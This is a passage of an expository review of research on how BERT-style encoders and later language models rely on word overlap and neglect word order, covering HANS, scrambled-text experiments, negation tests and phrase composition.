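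Templates can easily produce nonsense such as *The book read the student*, which a model could reject as implausible without looking at the premise. HANS avoids this by using a core vocabulary of people (doctors, lawyers, actors) and verbs that fit any of them, so swapping the subject and object always leaves a sentence as plausible as the original. The verbs also had to occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in every grammatical pattern the test required. Otherwise a model might fail on *The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer* only because it had never seen *believed* followed by a clause.

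HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and counts both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) points out that this scoring favours non-entailment, because a model that picked one of the three MultiNLI labels at random would be scored as answering non-entailment two times out of three.

BERT's errors went the other way. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MultiNLI, where it scored 84 percent, and got these accuracies on HANS:

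| Heuristic | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

A model that always answered "entailment" would score 100 in the first column and 0 in the second, and BERT comes close. It wrongly answered every time that *The judge called the lawyer* entails *The lawyer called the judge*. With conjunctions, as in *The actor and the doctor saw the artist* → *The actor saw the doctor*, it was right 39 percent of the time. It was also right about half the time when the hypothesis was a clause that followed *if* or *unless* and need not be true. But for sentences like *Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned*, it always answered that *The doctors resigned* was entailed.

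Crowd workers also find HANS hard. They averaged 76 percent, compared with 92 percent for the same kind of workers on MultiNLI. Some of the sentences are of a type known to mislead readers. After reading *As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic*, for example, some people believe that Jerry played the violin. But the workers were right about equally often on entailed pairs (75 percent) and non-entailed ones (77 percent), so they were probably not using the overlap rule. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97 percent.

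This BERT is a cross-encoder, so HANS tests the decision rule it applies to pairs. The result doesn't show that its vectors lack the information about who called whom. It also doesn't quite prove that word overlap triggers the answer, because every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise. Overlap therefore never varies, and a model that labeled any short, simple pair about lawyers and actors "entailment" would get the same scores.

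### What MultiNLI teaches about overlap

Models may learn the heuristics because they usually give the right answer on the training examples they apply to. McCoy and colleagues counted the MultiNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In 2,158 of them the premise entails the hypothesis, and in 261 it doesn't, so the lexical overlap rule is right 89 percent of the time. The constituent rule is right in 1,004 cases and wrong in 58.

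Even the exceptions to the overlap rule give a model less reason to abandon it than they might. One does show that word order matters, because *A subcategory of accuracy is consistency* doesn't entail *Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency*. But in 133 of the 261, only the premise contains a negation, as in *I don't care* and *I care*. A model can fit those pairs by learning that a *not* missing from the hypothesis means contradiction, and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

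Some evidence also suggests that the smaller BERT could have done better. An earlier study had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling the subject of a sentence from its object. McCoy and colleagues think BERT probably still had this information, since a short round of fine-tuning was unlikely to erase it, but that the examples in MultiNLI didn't clearly show how it bears on entailment.

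To test this, they added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MultiNLI, about 8 percent of its size. BERT then scored close to 100 percent on all six parts of HANS, and its MultiNLI score barely changed, going from 84.1 to 84.4 percent. The recurrent network ESIM improved just as much. Decomposable Attention still failed where word order mattered, because it ignores word order.

BERT might simply have memorized the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment five times, each time leaving six of the 30 templates out of the added data and testing on those six. These are some of BERT's accuracies on templates it had not seen:

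| Withheld template | Correct label | MultiNLI only | With the other HANS templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The senators mentioned the artist.* → *The artist mentioned the senators.* | non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
| *The lawyer that thanked the judge called the doctor.* → *The judge called the doctor.* | non-entailment | 1 | 93 |
| *Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned.* → *The doctors resigned.* | non-entailment | 0 | 17 |
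| *The senators were helped by the managers.* → *The senators helped the managers.* | non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
| *The authors were supported by the tourists.* → *The tourists supported the authors.* | entailment | 100 | 0 |
| *Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors.* → *The banker ran.* | entailment | 100 | 3 |

The first two rows are impressive because BERT was never trained on simple subject-object swaps. It learned from other constructions that swapping subject and object changes a sentence's meaning, and applied this to the simple swaps.

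When the added data contained only entailed passives, however, BERT labelled all the non-entailed ones as entailed. When it contained only non-entailed passives, BERT got all the entailed ones wrong, although it had been right about them before. It had apparently learned a new, narrower shortcut that passives go with one label. In the last row, the added data contained no *because* or *unless* clauses of this kind, and BERT went from labelling nearly everything as entailed to labelling nearly everything as non-entailed.

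McCoy and colleagues also tested the augmented BERT on comparative sentences from Dasgupta and colleagues. Its accuracy on short non-entailed pairs rose from 28 to 73 percent, but on long ones it rose only from 26 to 33 percent, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short.

The training data therefore explain the direction of BERT's errors and why the same network does much better when the data contradict the heuristics. But they can't be the whole explanation. SPINN, a network that builds its sentence vectors along a parse tree, was trained on the same MultiNLI pairs and did slightly better than BERT on non-entailed subsequences, though much worse on MultiNLI itself. The data also can't explain why two copies of BERT trained on the same pairs disagree.

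### One hundred BERTs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top. On MultiNLI, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two gave the same label to 93 percent of the items on average. But on pairs where the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

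The table shows the five kinds of non-entailed pairs for the lexical overlap heuristic, with the single BERT from the original HANS study for comparison:

| Non-entailed pairs | Original BERT | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Prepositional phrase | 25 | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause | 18 | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Conjunction | 39 | 12 | 45 | 72 |
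| Passive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The original BERT scored below the mean in every row, so its often-quoted 0 percent on swaps was partly bad luck. The main conclusion still holds, because across all five rows the average run scored 28 percent and none scored above 55. On the subsequence and constituent pairs, the runs varied less and all scored poorly, with maximums of 14 and 24 percent respectively.

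Pretraining adds its own randomness. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times from different random starting points and fine-tuned each version five times. Two fine-tuned models agreed on 88 percent of the non-entailed HANS pairs if they came from the same pretrained version and 82 percent if they came from different ones. Accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretrained versions. Showing that one architecture handles syntax better than another therefore requires testing more than one model of each.

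### Two valleys in the loss surface

The 100 runs must have ended with different weights, and McCoy, Min and Linzen suspected that training has many equally good places to stop. Training is usually pictured as a walk downhill through a landscape. Each location is a possible setting of BERT's 110 million weights, its height is the loss (a measure of error on the task), and the walk ends at the bottom of a valley. If several valleys are equally deep on MultiNLI, small accidents early in training decide which one a run reaches, and you can't tell which from the MultiNLI score.

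Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, checked this on the same 100 models by walking in a straight line from one to another. With weights θ_A and θ_B, the points on the line are

θ_α = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B,  with α between 0 and 1

At each point they measured the loss L on ordinary MultiNLI items. The height of the barrier between the two models is the most by which this loss exceeds a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends:

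barrier(A, B) = max over α of [ L(θ_α) − (α L(θ_A) + (1 − α) L(θ_B)) ]

For example, if both models have a loss of 0.5 and the loss peaks at 0.7 halfway between them, the barrier is 0.2. Two models in the same valley have little or no barrier between them.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that did best on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs with the five that did worst. They found hardly any loss barrier between models in the same group, but a clear one between models from different groups. They then grouped all the models by a refined version of this measure, using only MultiNLI items, and a model's group predicted how well it did on the lexical overlap pairs. So the difference between the runs is visible in ordinary data if one looks at the loss between models rather than at their scores.

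The better group, however, did worse than the others on the constituent pairs. Juneja and colleagues describe the two valleys as favouring different heuristics. Models in the smaller valley treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one use syntax but tend to assume, wrongly, that a complete clause inside the premise must be true.

Longer training doesn't always move a model out of the worse valley. Juneja and colleagues followed models during fine-tuning on Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for detecting duplicate questions. Models near the border between valleys sometimes drifted into the better one, while those deep inside the worse valley settled further into it.

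Separate valleys explain the spread between runs well, but they don't explain why both kinds of valley exist or why even the best of the 100 models failed on passives.

### More pretraining, and a few rare examples

Larger models with more pretraining do better on HANS. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned several on MultiNLI. In the HANS column, which covers all 30,000 pairs, always answering "entailment" scores 50:

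| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller, without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT, smaller | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT, larger | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 89.1 | 77.1 |

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. It improves on BERT much more on HANS than on MultiNLI. If the larger RoBERTa correctly labeled nearly all the entailed pairs in HANS, as such models usually do, then it correctly labeled somewhat more than half of the non-entailed pairs.

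Pretraining helps models learn from rare counterexamples to the heuristics, but Tu and colleagues found that the models still need to see some during fine-tuning. They removed the non-entailed MultiNLI pairs that shared the most words, since these contradict the overlap heuristic. HANS accuracy fell steadily as they removed more. Once they had removed 6.4 percent of the data, most pretrained models scored about as badly as the model without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop.

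BERT's MultiNLI score stops improving after about three passes through the data, which is where most researchers stop. Its HANS score keeps rising until about the tenth pass because the rare examples take longer to learn, so stopping when the MultiNLI score levels off is too early for HANS. The smaller BERT scored 62.5 percent here, against 53.8 percent in the original HANS study, partly because it trained for up to 20 passes.

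More pretraining helps less when the sentences are harder. PAWS is a set of question pairs with nearly the same words and often different meanings, such as *Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?* and *Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?* Models fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs scored between 36 and 43 percent on it, and more pretraining barely helped. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, every model soon reached 100 percent on HANS, but they struggled to reach 90 percent on PAWS. HANS sentences are short and come from a few templates, so a few hundred counterexamples in MultiNLI may help a lot.

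Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how much pretraining a model needs before it prefers a linguistic rule to a superficial one. They fine-tuned models on training sets that fit both rules. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 has a main verb ending in *-ing* and the word *the* somewhere before *a*, while sentences labelled 0 have neither property. The fine-tuned model then labels new sentences that have only one of the two properties, and its answers show which rule it adopted.

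There are 20 such tasks, which pair four linguistic features with five surface features. The score is a correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic rule. It is 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic rule, −1 for one that always follows the surface rule, and 0 for one with no preference. Separate control tasks, in which only one feature predicts the label, first check whether the model can learn each feature.

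Warstadt and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa models on between one million and one billion words and compared them with the standard smaller RoBERTa, which had seen about 30 billion. Models with little pretraining could already represent the linguistic features, but when a linguistic rule and a surface rule both fitted the fine-tuning data, they strongly favoured the surface rule. Only the standard RoBERTa favoured the linguistic rule with some regularity. Replacing up to 1 percent of the fine-tuning examples with ones that fit only the linguistic rule could make models in between favour that rule, and models with more pretraining needed fewer such examples.

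The tasks use single artificial sentences rather than NLI pairs, but the result supports the suspicion about BERT. Its 3.3 billion words of pretraining may have been enough for it to represent the relevant features but not to prefer them. This explanation doesn't account for the variation between runs, since all 100 BERTs had the same pretraining.

### Do the vectors separate what the classifier confuses?

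If BERT has the information, it should be detectable in the same model that fails. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MultiNLI, froze it, and fed it HANS pairs. They trained a new linear classifier on the final vector of the classification marker to separate entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. BERT's own classifier was right on 32 percent of the non-entailed pairs and 65 percent of HANS overall. The new classifier was right on 95.6 percent of HANS pairs it hadn't been trained on. With randomly shuffled labels, the same procedure reached 56 percent.

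The result was similar on the stress test for numbers, where BERT's own classifier scored 43 percent and the new one 97 percent.

Delbari and Pilehvar also plotted the vectors in three dimensions, where the three MultiNLI labels form three regions. Most HANS pairs lie in or near the entailment region, which is why BERT labels them as entailment. The two HANS classes are clearly separate from each other there, but the boundary learned from MultiNLI is in the wrong place to divide them. Delbari and Pilehvar's explanation is that fine-tuning never penalizes the model for where it places unfamiliar pairs.

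They apply the same argument to the differences between runs. One of their BERTs scored 67.6 percent on HANS and another 52.8 percent, but the new classifier scored about 95 percent with both. So they attribute the instability to the small classifier on top, which starts from random weights, rather than to the encoder.

An earlier experiment complicates that last step. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 BERTs on the lexical overlap pairs and joined the first layers of one model to the remaining layers of another. Swapping early layers barely reduced accuracy on MultiNLI. But when more than three quarters of the layers came from the first model, accuracy dropped significantly if a good model was paired with a bad one, and hardly at all if both were of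 the same kind. The encoders themselves therefore differ in their last few layers. The two findings are compatible if those layers determine where the HANS pairs fall relative to the boundary, without merging the two classes.

The 95.6 percent score may not show knowledge of entailment, because the new classifier learned from HANS labels and its test pairs came from the same 30 templates. Each template has a single correct label, so the classifier could succeed by recognizing the template. Shuffling the labels of individual pairs doesn't rule this out. A stricter control, similar to Hewitt and Liang's, would give each template a random label and test whether the classifier learns those labels just as easily. Training on some templates and testing on others would also help, though the earlier experiment with withheld templates suggests that the results would be mixed.

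The method doesn't succeed everywhere, which counts in its favour. For a BERT fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs, a new linear classifier separated the PAWS classes with only 61 percent accuracy, compared with 57 percent for shuffled labels. Moving the boundary wouldn't help much here, and the encoder's vectors probably don't hold the distinction in an accessible form.

Delbari and Pilehvar also doubt that the overlap cue in MultiNLI is the main cause of the problem. They sorted the training pairs into 100 bins by overlap and kept equal numbers of all three labels in each bin, so overlap no longer predicted the label. After training on the remaining 235,000 pairs, BERT improved from 32 to 49 percent on the non-entailed HANS pairs but dropped from 98 to 79 percent on the entailed ones, and its total score fell slightly.

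That is evidence against the simplest overlap explanation, in which removing the cue would be enough to fix the problem. But the training data could still be partly responsible. Balancing made BERT less likely to answer "entailment", so the cue had some effect. However, balancing added no examples that show what to use instead of overlap, and it discarded many examples, especially pairs with complete overlap, because few of those are non-entailed. The 30,000 added HANS pairs did supply such examples, and training on them improved BERT's performance.

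### HANS in 2026

The original failure is still easy to reproduce. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scores 84.6 percent on MultiNLI, 52.4 percent on HANS and 9.5 percent on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, which is near the bottom of the range for the 100 BERTs. *UNMASK* also introduces a method that looks for shortcuts in the training data and trains BERT to rely on them less. It raised the score on the non-entailed overlap pairs to 54 percent and lowered the MultiNLI score by about one point. The 54 percent is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 19 points, so the method reduces the use of the heuristic, but by an amount that varies widely between runs.

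There is less evidence on large language models, and it mostly concerns fine-tuned ones. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MultiNLI. Adding general plain-language guidance about the task improved their HANS scores, mainly on the non-entailed pairs, so models fine-tuned on few examples still seem prone to the heuristics. Because HANS has been public since 2019, a good score from a recent model could partly reflect HANS-like sentences in its training text and would need confirmation on new constructions.

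*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) provides indirect evidence. It tested language models on inference pairs that involve metaphors and found that the models generally did worse when the sentences were longer and overlapped less in wording. The paper suggests that overlap may explain the models' strong results on some of the datasets. Because the datasets also differ in other ways, this correlation needs to be checked with a controlled test.

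Models can also learn the heuristic from new datasets. On the unfiltered data for *SEA-NLI*, the dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, a rule based only on the Jaccard overlap of a pair reached an F1 score of 57. The rule predicts "entailment" when the overlap is high, "contradiction" when it is middling and "neutral" when it is low. Filtering lowered its score to 54 on the normal version of the dataset and to 40 on the hard one.

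## Do these encoders use word order and combine word meanings?

Most fine-tuned BERTs fail on HANS examples in which the subject and object are swapped, but HANS covers only one task and a few kinds of sentence. Researchers have tested how much encoders depend on word order in general by scrambling entire datasets, including pretraining text.

Tracking word order is only part of combining word meanings. An encoder could record the position of every word and still not capture the difference in meaning between *law school* and *school law*, so other tests compare the vectors of whole phrases with how people interpret them.

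### Scrambled sentences

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, trained NLI models on ordinary MultiNLI and tested them on 100 scrambled versions of each pair. They shuffled the premise and hypothesis separately so that no word kept its position. One premise, *Boats in daily use lie within feet of the fashionable bars and restaurants*, entails the hypothesis *There are boats close to bars and restaurants*. In one version, the hypothesis became *bars restaurants are There and to close boats*, and the larger RoBERTa still answered "entailment".

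It isn't obvious what a model should answer here. A scrambled sentence describes no situation, so strictly speaking it can't entail anything. A model that recognized this might always answer "neutral", and one that was merely confused might spread its answers over the three labels. A model that only looks at which words occur would give every scrambled pair the same label as the original, right or wrong. The results on MultiNLI are closest to this last pattern:

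| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Scrambled versions given the correct label, original answer right | Scrambled versions given the correct label, original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, larger | 90.6 | 70.7 | 38.3 |
| DistilBERT, a compressed BERT | 80.0 | 77.5 | 34.3 |
| InferSent | 65.8 | 84.2 | 35.9 |
| Any model that sees only which words occur | – | 100 | 0 |

The last column covers only pairs for which at least one scrambled version got the correct label. RoBERTa behaves less like a bag-of-words model than InferSent does, but it still keeps most of its correct answers when the sentences are scrambled into gibberish. Leftover fragments of the original order don't explain this, because even the versions that preserved the fewest neighbouring word pairs got the correct label 66 percent of the time.

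The paper's most prominent figure is that RoBERTa labeled at least one of the 100 scrambled versions correctly for 98.7 percent of the pairs. This is less informative than the 70.7 percent, because random guessing would also produce at least one correct label in 100 tries for practically every pair. RoBERTa wasn't guessing, though, since it gave these answers with high confidence.

Sinha and colleagues also gave two experts on NLI 200 scrambled pairs, all chosen because RoBERTa had labelled them correctly. The experts labelled 58.1 and 37.8 percent correctly. The paper concludes that people struggle where the model does not, but the selection guaranteed RoBERTa a score of 100 percent on this sample. RoBERTa had labelled the original, unscrambled version correctly for half the pairs and incorrectly for the other half. Going by the averages in the table, it would label about 54 percent of random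 scrambles of such pairs correctly, which is between the two experts' scores. The better expert's score also suggests that even a person can often work out the label from the words alone.

Training can easily change how a model reacts to scrambled text. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with an extra loss term that rewards maximal uncertainty about scrambled pairs. The share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled scramble fell from 98.4 to 32.8 percent, about what one would expect if the model gave all scrambled pairs the same label. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs went from 90.5 to 90.8 percent. RoBERTa can therefore tell ordered text from scrambled text, but this doesn't show that it uses word order to judge ordinary pairs. It could have learned to recognize scrambled text and kept its old rule for the rest.

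### Pretraining on scrambled text

These models were pretrained on ordinary text, so they could have used their knowledge of English to guess the original order. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), a second group led by the same researcher, removed that possibility by pretraining the smaller RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence shuffled. Such a model can learn which words occur together in sentences, but not their order. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary, unscrambled examples of each task. For comparison, they pretrained one model on text that kept runs of four words together, and another on text without sentences, made of words drawn at random according to their frequency.

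| Pretraining text | MultiNLI | PAWS | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.1 | 94.5 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled in runs of four words | 83.8 | 94.3 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled word by word | 82.6 | 89.7 | 59.0 |
| Random words | 71.9 | 58.6 | 65.4 |
| None | 65.7 | 56.6 | – |

On the tasks scored by accuracy, shuffling lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average. Even on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share nearly all their words, the model pretrained on fully shuffled text came within 5 points of the ordinary one. Sinha and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps mostly by teaching a model which words tend to occur together, and that grammar contributes little to these scores.

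In the last column, by contrast, shuffling makes a large difference. The column reports a test without fine-tuning, in which the model has to give the correct form of a masked verb a higher probability than the wrong one (*is* rather than *are*, for instance) when another noun stands between the verb and its subject. Guessing scores 50 percent. The ordinary model was right 91 percent of the time, and the shuffled one did no better than the model that had never seen a sentence. Ordinary pretraining evidently teaches RoBERTa a good deal about word order, but that knowledge barely improves its scores on most of the benchmark tasks.

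The trained probes from SentEval missed much of this difference. They predicted the tense of the main verb equally well from the ordinary and the shuffled model (87.8 and 87.9 percent), as one might expect, since averaged word vectors nearly solve that task. The ordinary model did clearly better on only a few of the ten tasks. The largest gap was in detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, where the ordinary model scored 81.8 percent and the shuffled model 58.4 percent.

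### How much order survives the shuffling

A model pretrained on shuffled text can still learn to use word order during fine-tuning. To measure this, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples too and tested the models on ordinary sentences. Accuracy hardly fell on Quora Question Pairs or on a task about whether a sentence answers a question, and it stayed above 80 percent on MultiNLI. It fell much further on PAWS, on the small inference dataset RTE, and on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Those three tasks depend on word order, and the models had been learning to use it from the fine-tuning examples.

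They also pretrained a RoBERTa on ordinary text without position vectors, so it could not use word order at any stage. It scored only 63.4 percent on MultiNLI and 57.2 percent on PAWS. These scores probably exaggerate the value of word order. Unlike BERT, RoBERTa has no vector that marks a word as part of the first or second sentence, so without position vectors it cannot distinguish the words of the premise from those of the hypothesis.

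Shuffled text may also contain more order than it seems to. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) probed models pretrained on shuffled sentences and found that they retain information about the original order. One likely source is that shuffling whole words keeps the pieces of a split word in sequence, so in *flightless*, *flight* still comes right before *less*. Some information remained even when the pieces themselves were shuffled, which Ravishankar and colleagues trace to a statistical link between a sentence's length and the words in it. For example, a word in fortieth place must come from a long sentence, and long sentences use somewhat different words from short ones, so a word's position still gives some information about which word it is.

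Most of these tasks come from GLUE. Their reply also covers other language understanding tasks, many of which require knowledge of word order, often more than a model can learn through fine-tuning alone.

### Does the model ignore order, or does the task not need it?

*Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) lists three possible reasons why models trained on shuffled text score well: the tasks don't require word order, the models don't rely on it, or shuffling doesn't destroy the part of it that matters. The paper adds that none of these explanations has been widely validated. All three could be true at once.

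*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) offers the best evidence about how much the tasks depend on word order. Scrambling the input lowered scores on nearly all GLUE tasks, but the drop was small or disappeared when a language model first rearranged the scrambled words into the most likely order. In most English sentences, then, the words largely determine their order. For example, there is only one sensible way to arrange *boats*, *close*, *to* and *restaurants*. The exceptions are sentences like *The lawyer called the judge*, whose words can also form an equally plausible sentence with a different meaning. Sinha and colleagues make the related point that a model that reconstructs the most likely order still lacks information about the actual one.

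The better-supported explanation for the benchmark scores is therefore that the task seldom requires word order. This doesn't rule out a weakness in the models, since most fine-tuned BERTs also ignore order on HANS, where it determines the answer. The two explanations are probably linked, because training on a task that rarely depends on order does little to teach a model to use it.

### What BERT predicts without fine-tuning

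If fine-tuning teaches a model to pay less attention to word order, the pretrained model's predictions should be more sensitive to it. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested this by having BERT fill in the last word of sentences from psychology experiments.

BERT uses word order to make predictions. Ettinger tested it on a set of 34 two-sentence items. In one, the first sentence mentions a man who has scored another touchdown, and the second ends with *a good game of …*. The larger BERT's top prediction was the word people expected (here, *football*) 35.3 percent of the time, but only 17.4 percent when Ettinger scrambled the first sentence. Many of the items it still got right after scrambling contained a word that strongly hinted at the answer, such as *touchdown* or *checkmate*.

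A harder set reverses who does what. One sentence begins *the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had …*, where *served* is a good ending. Its partner has *which waitress the customer had …*, where *served* is a poor one. Ettinger compared the probability that BERT gives to the same word in the two versions:

| | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Higher probability in the right version | 75.0 | 86.4 |
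| Higher by more than 0.01 | 31.8 | 43.2 |

BERT usually gives a word a higher probability in the version of the sentence where it fits, but the difference is often tiny. When people complete the sentences, the share who choose the word differs between the two versions by 0.233 on average. When the customer and the waitress switched roles, the larger model's probability for *served* dropped by 0.6, yet *served* remained BERT's first choice. The smaller model predicted killing both when a bear acted on a girl and when a girl acted on a bear. Ettinger attributes such errors more to weak knowledge of what typically happens between, for example, waitresses and customers than to insensitivity to word order.

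The negation test, on which BERT got its perfect score for prompts like *a robin is a …*, pairs each of 18 nouns with a true and a false ending, with and without *not*. In the sentences with *not*, neither size of BERT ever preferred the ending that made the sentence true.

The sentences that produced the score of zero are unusual. Hardly anyone writes *a robin is not a tree*, and *a robin is not a* has thousands of true endings, none of them likely. When Ettinger used more natural sentences, such as one about smokers who find that quitting *isn't very* easy, the larger BERT preferred the true ending in every negated case and the smaller one did in 87.5 percent. On deliberately unnatural sentences, both scored zero again. There were only 16 of these extra items. Ettinger argues that statements like the natural ones appear more often in the training text, so BERT could get them right without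 understanding *not* in general.

Ettinger chose these experiments because an early electrical response in the human brain, about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, is also insensitive to the negation and to the reversed roles. People do take both into account when given time.

### Negation in 2026

Generative language models have improved enormously since then, but simple negated questions still trip many of them up. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models pairs of questions such as *What is the capital of Spain?* and *What is not the capital of Spain?* They looked only at cases where the model had answered the first question correctly, and counted how often it gave the same answer to the second:

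| Model | Same answer repeated |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 37.4 |

The other three models fell within this range. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. The models were more likely to repeat answers they had been more confident in. One would hope for the opposite, since a person can rule out Madrid because they know it is the capital.

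Yoon and colleagues traced the reason inside several of the open models. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the word *not* weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer and strengthens others that favour the answer's general category and a few stock alternatives, such as Paris. One attention component put 36 percent of its attention on words like *Spain* in the ordinary question. In the negated question, this fell to 9 percent when the model succeeded but only to 17 percent when it failed. The negation therefore has an effect even in the failures, but one too weak to overturn a well-supported answer. Training that applies a larger correction for more confident answers raised the share of changed answers from 47 to 85 percent on five datasets not used in training.

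This test of understanding has some of the same weakness as the robin sentences. A question like *What is not the capital of Spain?* is odd enough that a reader might take the *not* for a slip. But Yoon and colleagues checked that the negated questions were grammatical and unambiguous, and their measurements inside the network suggest a real weakness in how it handles *not*. The result also concerns models that generate text, so it doesn't directly apply to BERT.

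### Phrases made of the same two words

Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, tested how encoders combine word meanings in two-word phrases. They used 3,345 pairs of phrases that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. For example, *average person* and *ordinary citizen* have a rating of 0.724. Yu and Ettinger computed a vector for each phrase in five pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa, and measured how well the cosine similarities correlated with the ratings. They did this for every layer and for several ways of getting a phrase vector, such as averaging the vectors of its words or using the vector of the classification marker.

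On the full set, averaged vectors correlated well with human ratings. But similar phrases often share words, and a phrase vector that contains nothing except its two words would benefit from that. Yu and Ettinger therefore repeated the test on the 410 pairs in which both phrases consist of the same words in opposite order:

| Phrase | Reversed | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| adult female | female adult | 0.812 |
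| arms control | control arms | 0.473 |
| law school | school law | 0.382 |

The two phrases in every pair now contain the same words, so word overlap can't predict which pairs have high ratings. If phrase vectors were averages of fixed word vectors, each pair would have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. Contextual vectors can differ, and if they reflected the meaning of the phrase, *law school* and *school law* should be further apart than *adult female* and *female adult*. The correlations dropped to roughly zero for many models and layers. Placing the phrases in full sentences helped a little, but the best correlation stayed below 0.3.

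Some of that drop might be statistical, because pairs made of the same words probably differ less in similarity than pairs in the full set, and a narrower range of ratings lowers correlation. Cosine could also miss a distinction that the vectors contain, as it does with opposites. Yu and Ettinger tested the second possibility by training a small classifier to decide from the vectors of two phrases whether they were paraphrases. Its accuracy was over 90 percent on ordinary pairs but fell to just above the 50 percent expected from guessing when every pair shared exactly half of its words. With sentence context, accuracy on those pairs reached about 60 percent at best.

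That second result is weak evidence about composition, and the reversed phrases are a cleaner test. One of the controlled paraphrases is *communication infrastructure* and *telecommunications infrastructure*, and the matching non-paraphrase is *data infrastructure*. Knowing that *communication* is closer in meaning to *telecommunications* than to *data* is enough to classify both correctly, without any composition. BERT's vectors surely encode the similarity of single words to some extent, but a classifier that scores near chance on such pairs has failed to extract even that, so its failure isn't specific to composition.

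The models did well on an older test in which the vector for *horse ran* should be closer to *gallop* than to *dissolve*, and the vector for *color ran* should be closer to *dissolve*. But *horse* is close to *gallop* on its own, so a model could pass by merely mixing the two word vectors. Yu and Ettinger could not filter out such cases because the set had only 16 combinations of phrase and test word.

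### Training on swapped words

If pretrained models rely on word overlap, training them on data where overlap is useless might force them to combine word meanings. PAWS seems suited to this, since its sentence pairs were made by swapping words within sentences and by translating sentences into another language and back. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2021) fine-tuned the same five models on 11,988 such pairs derived from Quora questions, then repeated their phrase tests.

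The models learned the task, with accuracies between 80 and 91 percent, but their phrase vectors did not improve. On the reversed phrases, correlations fell slightly at many layers for most models.

Yu and Ettinger suspected a cue in PAWS and found one in how far a swapped word moves. Take the pair *There are also specific discussions, public profile debates and project discussions* and *There are also public discussions, profile specific discussions, and project discussions*, which are not paraphrases. Counting punctuation marks as words, *specific* is in fourth place in the first sentence and eighth in the second, so it has moved by 4. Dividing by the length of the longer sentence gives the relative swapping distance:

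relative distance = distance moved / max(length 1, length 2) = 4 / 14 = 0.29

Pairs with short distances tend to be paraphrases, and pairs with long ones tend not to be. This makes sense because swapping two adjacent words in a list rarely changes the meaning much, whereas moving a word across the sentence usually attaches it to something else. A linear classifier given only the distance labelled 71.3 percent of pairs correctly.

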